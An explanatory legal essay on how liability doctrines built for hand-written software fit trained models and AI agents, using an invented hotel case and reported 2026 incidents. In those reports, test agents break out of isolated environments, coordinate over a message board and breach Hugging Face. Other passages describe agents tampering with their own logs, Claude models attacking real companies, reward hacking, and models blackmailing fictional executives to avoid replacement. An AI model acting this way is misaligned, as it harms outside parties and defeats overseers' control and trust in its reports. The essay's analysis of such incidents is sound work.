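# Legal doctrines that assume software does what its author specified, and where learned systems break them

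## What the law takes for granted about software, and how trained models differ

Software liability rules determine who is legally responsible when a program injures someone, breaks into a computer, places an order or copies a text. Most of these rules were developed for programs that people wrote line by line. When such a program caused harm, a court could look for the person who wrote the faulty instruction or the business that sold or used the program.

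A conventional program is software whose behaviour follows from instructions a person wrote, including the mistakes in them. Much of the software now in use is made differently. Developers, the companies that train AI models, use data or rewards to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good enough, and nobody writes down the behaviour that results. Software made this way is called a learned system, or trained model. The difference matters more once a learned system can act as well as answer. An AI agent is a learned system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, and a system does not gain that status because engineers call it an agent.

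Nobody can sue or prosecute software. As the Law Commission of England and Wales observed in *AI and the Law* (2025), AI systems have no legal personality, so for every harm, either a person or company is legally responsible or whoever was harmed bears the loss.

### The machine that does what it is ordered to do

The older picture of the computer predates any working computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer controlled by punched cards that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last note (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She then set out the cards for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used to expand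 certain functions. Twenty-five operation cards are enough to compute any number in the sequence, and Lovelace could explain what each card does. Card 1, for example, multiplies *n* by two, and cards 13 to 23 repeat once more for each further number.

In an earlier note, she wrote that nobody needs to have worked out a formula beforehand, as long as someone knows the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the moon. Of about 295 published coefficients, only 101 agreed exactly between the astronomers who had calculated them, and she expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation. So even on the classic account, a program's author fixes the steps but may still learn something from the result, which means that surprising output alone does not distinguish learned systems from conventional ones.

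Judges came to hold much the same view. Calo (2017), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, searched the headnotes of American cases for the word "robot" and found courts applying it to people, nearly always to mean someone who cannot depart from instructions. In *Frye v. Baskin*, a 1950 Missouri case, a boy named John talked a girl who could not drive into taking the wheel of his father's Jeep. He called out one direction, then the opposite one, and she crashed. The father sued her and lost. The court reasoned that she had been "the instrumentality by which John drove the car", so any negligence was John's. Courts viewed real machines the same way. In 1987, a Maryland court held that the singing mechanical puppets at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants did not "perform" music for the purposes of a tax, because a pre-programmed robot has no skill and leaves no room for spontaneous error. In 1977, a New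 York judge wrote, "Computers can only issue mandatory instructions", a line quoted by Herbosch (2025) in *Liability for AI Agents*.

Calo accepts that this described the robots that had reached the courts up to then fairly accurately. But judges may apply the description to machines it does not fit, and Calo had already concluded in *Robots in American Law* (2016) that jurists' views of robots were poor and increasingly out of date.

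### Five assumptions

The law makes several separate assumptions about software, and a learned system can break one without breaking another. All of them hold for a very small program that a hotel might run every midnight. The program reads the number of clean towels from the laundry's records. If fewer than 200 remain, it orders 100 from the supplier at the listed price. Otherwise it does nothing.

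- The *specification assumption* is that an intended behaviour exists against which someone can compare the actual behaviour. For the towel program it is the rule just given. An order for 90 is wrong, and anyone who has read the rule can see that.
- The *tracing assumption* is that each behaviour goes back to a choice some person made. The number 100 is in the program because a programmer typed it, perhaps at the housekeeper's request.
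- The *foresight assumption* is that the author could have known in advance what the program would do. With one condition and two outcomes, a pencil is enough.
- The *constancy assumption* is that the program behaves the same way on each run and after release. A count of 150 brings the same order in March as in January, until someone edits the file.
- The *instrument assumption* is that software only carries out an act some person has decided on. The hotel decided to buy towels on these terms, and the program sends the message, much as the girl turned the wheel for John.

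Software engineers have their own version of the first of these. In *All Agents Created Equal?*, a study of product liability, Lerch defines a *specification* as a description of what a program is supposed to do, and an *implementation* as the concrete instructions that do it. A program is correct when the two match. Lerch rightly distinguishes this engineering notion of correctness from the legal notion of a defect, since a program can match its specification and still be useless or dangerous to the buyer.

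All five assumptions hold less well for large conventional programs. Hundreds of people may have written such a program, and no one understands all of it. As Lerch points out, nobody can prove that a sensor or a customer will supply the kind of input the program requires, and a circuit may fail. The assumptions are still good enough for legal work, because an investigator with the source code and enough time can normally find the instructions that produced an event.

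### How developers train a model

With a learned system there may be no such instruction to find. The reason lies in how developers make one.

A language model starts as a network of simple calculating units whose connections carry numerical *weights*, set more or less at random. Training begins with prediction. The training program takes a passage of text, hides what comes next and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to word fragments). Say the passage reads "the guest asked for a clean" and the next word is "towel". The program measures the error with a formula, commonly

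loss = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right word. If *p* was 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. If it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The program then calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a tiny distance in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the result as features that the model has discovered in the data, where a programmer would once have coded them by hand. In a model that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without anyone having defined a face.

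The next stage is training by reward. The developer sets the model tasks, and its attempts are scored by human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. This stage, part of what developers call post-training, has grown in importance, and the *International AI Safety Report* attributes much of the improvement since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation when models are used.

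A score measures how well a model did a task but does not specify how to do it. If a developer rewards low energy bills, a model can earn points by timing the thermostat well or by closing an air vent, unless the scoring rule also accounts for air quality. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

People write the training program, choose the data and design the scores, and every line of that code is conventional. But the code specifies almost nothing about what the model will do. Lerch notes that the same general architecture can learn any number of different tasks, and the weights determine which one a model performs. The weights are a file of numbers, often many billions of them. No entry in the file means "order towels" or "never close the vents". Each output depends on a great many weights, which also affect many other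 outputs. Herbosch gives the example of a spam filter that, after training on examples of spam and ordinary mail, classifies new messages by rules that no developer programmed.

Developers also write down how they hope their models will behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document calls Anthropic's training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and says that some of Claude's conduct will probably not fit what it describes. It also says that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, including where this does the person no good, might pick up a general habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. The document records intended behaviour, but it does not supply the missing specification,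 because no instruction in the software makes that behaviour happen. The same is true of the instructions that a business types into an AI agent before setting it to work. They are input to the model, and the weights determine how it responds.

Testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Lerch describes machine learning as merely approximative, meaning that nobody can guarantee the right result on every input without testing every input, which is impossible for something like a car in traffic. Some manufacturers therefore write the traffic rules as explicit code that constrains the learned parts. An ordering agent could likewise be limited by a conventional line of code that blocks any purchase above $1,000, and a failure of that line would be a conventional software fault.

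### Deterministic and specified

Software is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever the input and internal state are the same, and *specified* if someone set down what it should do. Either property can occur without the other. Lawyers often conflate them when they describe conventional software as predictable and trained models as random. The Law Commission comes close to this when it explains that older, rule-based systems received their rules from people and were *therefore* more "determinative", in that the same input produces the same output.

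If the towel program chose among six suppliers by rolling a simulated die, nobody could predict which one would get tonight's order, so the program would no longer be deterministic. But its author would still have named all six and given each a one-in-six chance, and an order to a seventh would clearly be an error. Calo gives a similar example of a program that multiplies whatever number it receives by a random one. The answer is unknown in advance, but it will certainly be a number.

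A language model produces a list of probabilities for the next word, and the surrounding software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. This is one reason the same question can get different answers. An operator can instead set the software to always pick the most probable word. The output is then nearly repeatable, though hardware and shared servers can still cause some variation, but it is still text that nobody chose.

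| | Same output each time | Output varies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone set the behaviour down | The towel program | The towel program with a die |
| Nobody set the behaviour down | A model that always takes the most probable word | A model that draws words at random |

Calo calls what is new "emergent behavior", meaning conduct that is both nondeterministic and "genuinely surprising". Requiring surprise seems right, but requiring nondeterminism seems unnecessary, because a model with its random sampling switched off can surprise its developers in the same way every time. Calo's caution that the word "autonomous" suggests an intention to act, which the machines lack, is worth keeping. Amazon's warehouse system may shelve a Harry Potter book beside children's toothpaste because the same customers order both. No programmer foresaw that arrangement, but it doesn't mean the system has a will of its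 own.

Repeatability is useful to a court because it helps investigators run the event again. It also partly supports the assumption that the software's behaviour stays constant, but only until the developer replaces the model or the agent's stored notes change. It does not establish what the software was intended to do if there was no intended behaviour.

### Bugs and misaligned behaviour

Suppose the programmer of the towel program had typed 10,000 where the rule called for 100. This bug, a mistake in a written instruction, would make every order go wrong in the same way. An engineer could identify the line, look up who wrote it and when, correct it, and be confident that the fault was gone. Four of the five assumptions would still hold, and the instrument assumption would fail only in an ordinary way, as it does when a clerk miswrites what the employer wanted.

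An AI agent can order 10,000 towels without containing a line of code that specifies that order. The order may result partly from text in the training data, a scoring rule that penalised shortages, a vague request from the hotel, or random word selection. More training can make such orders less likely, but it may also change other behaviour, and the developer has no single line to delete instead. *Misaligned behaviour* is behaviour that departs from what the system's developer, deployer or user wanted, though no one attacked the system and no component failed. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which a leading developer gave 16 advanced models email access and simple tasks in a fictitious company, then told them that they faced replacement or that the company's goals had changed. Some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked sensitive information to fictional competitors, in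 some cases despite an express direction not to. The situations were staged, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. They do show that a learned system can act against a written prohibition, whereas in a conventional system the prohibition would itself be part of the program.

How much this upsets the law is disputed. Herbosch thinks that many scholars exaggerate, and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs adjustments but not a new foundation. Courts already cope with uncertain causes in medical negligence, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with proper treatment. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view of private law in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. It concluded that existing law can largely deal with such harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT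 says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission is less settled. It regards "liability gaps", harms for which no person is liable, as possible but by no means certain. Much depends on the rule. Courts don't need a specification to decide whether a company took reasonable care, but they can't apply a rule about what a person intended without a person whose intentions they can examine.

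### The hotel case

An invented case shows how several such rules apply to one set of facts. A developer trains a model. A second company, the deployer, builds it into a product and sells it as an agent for managing buildings and supplies. A hotel, the user, starts using the agent, and in a single night it does four things.

1. It shuts off the ventilation to save energy, and carbon monoxide injures a guest.
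2. It enters a supplier's stock system with a password that it found in a shared file.
3. It orders 10,000 towels at $5 each instead of 100, which makes the bill $50,000 instead of $500.
4. It publishes a brochure that contains a photographer's text.

No outsider attacked the system and no component failed. Nobody at the developer, the deployer or the hotel had written an instruction requiring any of the four acts.

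## Establishing what the system did and what it was meant to do

By morning, a guest is ill and a supplier expects $50,000, but the hotel does not yet know which command closed the vents, what information the agent had at the time, or whether anyone had told it to leave the ventilation alone. The agent's code and weights explain very little, so an investigator has to rely on the records from that night and whatever people had written beforehand about how the agent should behave.

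### Preserving the record

Some of this evidence disappears quickly, so the hotel should first preserve the logs on machines the agent did not control: the building controller's list of commands to the vents, the supplier's record of logins and orders, and the website's publishing history. It should then preserve everything the model received that night, including the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a deployer places before the user's input), the hotel's own messages, the files the agent opened and any notes it had stored on earlier nights.

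The hotel also needs the exact model version and the settings, such as the degree of randomness, the tools and passwords the agent could use, any spending limit, and whether safety filters were on. Many agents generate text between actions in which they work through the task, called a *chain of thought*. The developer or deployer may hold this text where the hotel can't see it, so the hotel should write to both on the first day and ask them to keep it.

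Sensible security measures can make it harder to investigate what a system did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed are the fullest public example of this kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could not run experiments on the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also reports that most of the transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' virtual computers sometimes reset and lost recent activity.

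An agent's own transcript can also be false. If the hotel's agent reported at 2 a.m. that the ventilation was normal, that proves only that it produced the report. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had tampered with parts of the record so that it showed one command while the computer ran another. These cases were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. An investigator should therefore check the transcript against a log that the agent could not alter.

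### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent must break into a target program and retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran these tests without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It relied on an isolated test environment to keep the models off the internet. The agents were also supposed to work separately from one another.

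From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many with tasks that nobody could complete. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, which was an accident of how they built the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from that group.

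Agents that were stuck found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, reached the internet and used a shared software service as a message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process its datasets), gained full control of at least one underlying server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test data, including a 731 MB file.

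Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they start from different events. Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, reported that it ran from July 9 to July 13, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from July 11.

Hugging Face could work out what had happened on its own machines but not who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company had used to reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials involved. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried them out, but not which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. The model mainly responsible turned out to be a research model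 that OpenAI had never released.

OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI also disclosed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

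METR showed how the agents had worked together and what their reasoning contained. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to the unreleased model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. The agents had found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

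METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing credits, and its account is the closest to neutral. A court would still want to know its limits. OpenAI set the dates in scope, supplied the data and could redact the report. The transcripts often ran to millions of words, too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught several mistakes in that work and accepted that it might have missed deliberate deception. The two published accounts also disagree on how many working credentials an agent found on July 10. METR describes two, while OpenAI counts 14.

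### Evidence of what people intended

Once an investigator knows what the system did, they have to compare it with what the system was meant to do. The towel program's intended behavior was set out in a single written rule, but the evidence of what a learned system was meant to do is spread over several kinds of document, written by different people for different purposes.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Main weakness |
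|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | What the user asked for that night | Often vague, with the limits left unstated |
| The system prompt | What the deployer wanted and what it forbade | The model may not follow it |
| Published behaviour documents | How the developer wants its models to behave in general | Broad, and may not cover the model in question |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded, deliberately or by accident | Rarely public, and hard to connect with a single act |
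| Test results | What the model did under test, and what the company therefore knew | Conditions in use may differ |
| Marketing | What the seller led customers to expect | Written to sell |

These sources can easily conflict. Suppose the hotel had typed "cut the energy bill as far as you can", the deployer's system prompt said never to reduce ventilation below the legal minimum, and the deployer's website promised a building that runs itself. The system prompt is good evidence that the deployer did not want the vents closed, but it gives no reason to think the hotel knew about the restriction. The website may explain why nobody at the hotel was monitoring the system.

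OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, addresses some of these conflicts by ranking OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business building on the model, then the user's. Under that ranking, the agent should have followed the system prompt. The ranking is useful evidence of what the developer intended, but it does not bind a court. Whether such a document also establishes a product's "intended design" depends on product liability law.

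A document describing how a company wants its models to behave may also not cover the model in dispute. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its Claude models with its main, generally available models in mind, so a claimant who wanted to apply it to an internal research model would first have to show that Anthropic meant it to cover that model. Companies revise these documents, and the relevant version is the one in force at the time of the incident.

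A company's public assurances can be used as evidence against it. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, contrasts the company's statements about closely supervised testing with what happened in July. The complaint's claims are allegations, not findings.

The task itself is the best evidence of what the agents in the Hugging Face attack were meant to do. METR found that each agent was instructed to use one specified weakness in the target program and warned that any other approach would fail. The instructions did not mention attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". Some agents recognised the limit in their reasoning. One wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." It paused, and another agent then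 posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. By that stage, agents were taking orders from one another, and METR notes that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases.

OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent. It later found that one training run that contributed to the model had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test systems, and that these attempts became more common during the run. OpenAI did not want a break-in, but training the model to persist may have made one more likely. An investigator who asks only whether anyone ordered the attack, without checking the training records, will miss this possible connection.

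### When the instructions were wrong

Anthropic's test incidents had no such clear limit. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later identified a fourth, from January 2026, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

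In every case, the model had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had made this untrue. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it during the hour or so it was available.

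Nobody at Anthropic wanted real companies attacked, but an investigator has to infer that from the statement that everything was simulated. The prompts told the models to break into something and did not exclude any target. OpenAI's prompts set an express limit, which its agents exceeded, so it is much easier to show that those agents departed from their instructions.

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' reasoning repeatedly described real systems as simulated. It withdrew that view in September 2026, accepting that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the original run separately, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning showed clear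 recognition of such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of those replays.

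A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of what information a model had taken in than of why it acted, and a lawyer should be slow to treat it as either a confession or an excuse. A false statement about internet access also cannot explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

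### Running the system again

One way to settle a dispute about a machine is to run it again and see whether it does the same thing. This works well for the towel program but may prove little for a learned system, even if the developer still has the model and can restore the settings.

Anthropic's internal research model, for example, recognised during its incident that it was attacking a real company and stopped. In July Anthropic cited this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, for up to ten further actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Someone who saw only the original run would have thought the model fairly cautious, although a single replay would probably have given them the opposite impression.

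The text a system has already processed also affects what it does. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Rerunning the hotel's agent from the same instructions, but without the hours of activity that followed them, therefore tests a different situation.

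A language model can give different answers to the same request even with random sampling switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported giving a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set always to choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

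The cause was rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the calculations. Usually this makes no visible difference, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one is ranked first, and the text after it may change too.

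The researchers rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, though the system ran more slowly. An operator can therefore make a system repeatable if it plans ahead. The hotel probably couldn't repeat the run afterwards, because it would have to reproduce how busy the deployer's servers were at 2 a.m.

Rare failures are a problem of arithmetic. Suppose the agent closes the vents wrongly once in every 10,000 nights, and an expert runs 1,000 simulated nights to look for the fault. If the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it is

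(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. The likeliest result by far is that the expert finds nothing, and the deployer's lawyer tells the court that the system passed 1,000 tests.

What those clean runs do establish is an upper limit on the failure rate. To find it at 95% confidence, one asks what rate would leave only a 5% chance of 1,000 clean runs:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003.

The result rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3%, or one in 334. An agent that makes the decision once a night could still fail about once a year. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 clean runs, and that limit too would apply only to conditions like the simulated ones.

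The event may have happened even if reruns fail to reproduce it, and the building controller's log may prove that it did. If a rerun produces the fault, the hotel has shown that the system is capable of it. Often the most informative method is to change one condition, run many replays of each version and compare the rates, as Anthropic's researchers did. If the agent closes the vents in 4% of replays with the energy request and in none without it, the difference is evidence about the part the request played.

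### Courts that presume computers work

All of this depends on records, and a court needs some reason to trust them. English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. After the Law Commission recommended repeal, Parliament abolished this requirement in an Act of 1999, leaving the common-law presumption in place.

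The Post Office cases showed how hard it can be for defendants to challenge evidence from software. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls at branches across the country. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting. A defendant who blamed the software had to point to some evidence that it had gone wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

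In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The presumption contributed to the convictions because prosecutors did not have to start by proving that the figures were right. However, the Court of Appeal put most weight on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems it knew about.

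In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption, including whether software-generated output should be treated differently from material that software merely records, such as text messages. The presumption was still the law when the consultation closed that April, but later legislation may affect live cases.

Horizon was a conventional program, and investigators could eventually trace false shortfalls to particular bugs. The presumption fits a learned system less well. No component had failed when the hotel's agent closed the vents, so the agent may have been "working properly" in every engineering sense. A court can reasonably presume that the building controller recorded the time of a command correctly, but not that what the agent wrote about air quality was true.

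American federal courts already expect a party who relies on the output of a process or system to show that it produces accurate results. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would go further when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness. If the same opinion from a human would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, the machine's output would have to meet it too. The party would need to show that the output was based on sufficient facts or data and produced by reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

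The rule would not cover most of what the hotel needs to prove. The towel order is the act in dispute, not an opinion, and the supplier's server log is an ordinary business record. The rule would cover an AI-written analysis concluding from the logs that the energy request caused the vents to close, or an AI classification of transcripts like the ones METR used, if a party offered either without a human expert to answer for it.

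The judiciary's rules committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 16, 2026. A new rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it, so Rule 707 could not take effect before December 1, 2027.

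## Product liability: which test of defect fits a trained model

The guest who breathed carbon monoxide has no contract with the developer that trained the model or with the deployer that sold the agent to the hotel. In nineteenth-century America, that would usually have barred a claim, because only someone who had dealt directly with the seller could sue over a dangerous product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how judges abandoned this rule. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a defective car, allowed injured people to sue a careless manufacturer they had never dealt with. By mid-century, factories were making goods by methods that no customer could inspect, and courts imposed strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the injury even if it took all reasonable care.

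Strict product liability is attractive to someone injured by a learned system because they don't have to prove that a programmer was careless. They must still show that the system is a product and that it was defective, and the second is much harder to show.

### Whether software is a product

American courts have usually taken a product to be something you can touch. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but nonbinding summary of the law, defines products as tangible property distributed commercially, along with other things, such as electricity, that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Services don't count as products, largely because judges did not want doctors, accountants and architects to be liable for bad outcomes without proof of negligence.

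Ideas also fall outside the definition of a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the plaintiffs became severely ill from mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges thought a chart was a tool for direct use, while the mushroom book was "pure thought and expression". Sharkey points out that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom, and it isn't obvious whether the system's answer was more like the chart or the book.

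The Restatement also distinguishes software sold to a mass market, which it treats like goods, from software written for one customer, which it treats as a service. Under that distinction, a general chatbot looks like a product, and an agent that a developer has adjusted to imitate one law firm's work looks more like a service. Sharkey would instead ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. The hotel's agent counts as a product under either test if the deployer sells the same system to thousands of hotels. The deployer would have a better argument that the agent is not a product if it had trained a version on this one hotel's records.

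A 2025 chatbot case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, raised these distinctions. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using an app for talking to fictional characters, killed himself after months of conversations with it. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. She let the product claims proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling decided only that the claims could go forward.

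Conway separated complaints about content, which covered the characters' sexual remarks and comments about suicide, from complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. She treated the app as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

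That reasoning could cover almost anything a chatbot says, because almost any sentence is possible only through some design choice. A court can separate a video game's dialogue from its controls, since a scriptwriter writes one and an engineer writes the other. In a chatbot, the same training produces both the manner and the words. A court could easily classify a missing age check as design, but would find it harder to classify a tendency to agree with the user.

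Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She relied on a suggestion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that an algorithm written to remove a particular message carries out the platform owners' expressive choice, but that perhaps no person has made that choice if the owners leave the decision to an AI tool. The company's defence thus depended on a version of the instrument assumption, that software only carries out what a person has decided. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. No appeals court resolved the dispute. *The Warning Label*, by scenarica, reports that the parties settled as part of a package covering cases in four states.

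None of this should be much of an obstacle for the hotel guest, because the agent sent a command to close a vent, and closing a vent doesn't communicate an idea to anyone.

The rulings since *Garcia* leave the general question open. Courts had already split over social media. As Sharkey recounts, a California state judge rejected product claims partly because product liability assumes "a product is a static thing", while each user's experience of a platform differs. This constancy assumption would exclude most learned systems. A federal judge in the same state assessed the platforms feature by feature and let several claims continue. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* shows, courts are still deciding whether such features are products.

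The suits against OpenAI have so far produced mainly procedural rulings. According to the National Law Review, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve ChatGPT cases in February 2026. In April a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge doubted the parallel state case would resolve every issue. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

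Legislators can settle the matter more directly. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would make every AI system a product under federal law. Its definition includes symbolic models and "other algorithmic or computational methods", so it probably covers the midnight towel program. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the hotel might be able to use it to recover the cost of the 10,000 towels. Traditional product liability would normally exclude that claim because it focuses on physical injury and property damage.

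The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) classifies software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), and covers damage to natural persons. The guest could therefore claim under it, but the hotel company could not claim for the towels. If the deployer had put the agent on the market in the summer of 2026, the guest would have to rely on the 1985 directive, under which lawyers still argue about whether software is a product.

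Some claimants do not rely on product liability. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices and public nuisance. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents that allegedly broke into systems and, in one case, sent police a false report. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against the companies, so the groups do not have to prove that a defective product injured anyone.

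### Manufacturing defects and the missing blueprint

A manufacturing defect is normally the easiest kind to prove. Under section 2(a) of the Restatement (Third), a product has one when it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. The claimant compares the broken bottle with the design and does not have to show that the design was flawed.

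Every hotel normally gets the same model weights. If the file had been corrupted on its way to one hotel, that copy would be like the cracked bottle. Lerch reports that Wagner, a German scholar, thinks software can have a manufacturing defect only in roughly this kind of case, when a particular copy goes wrong.

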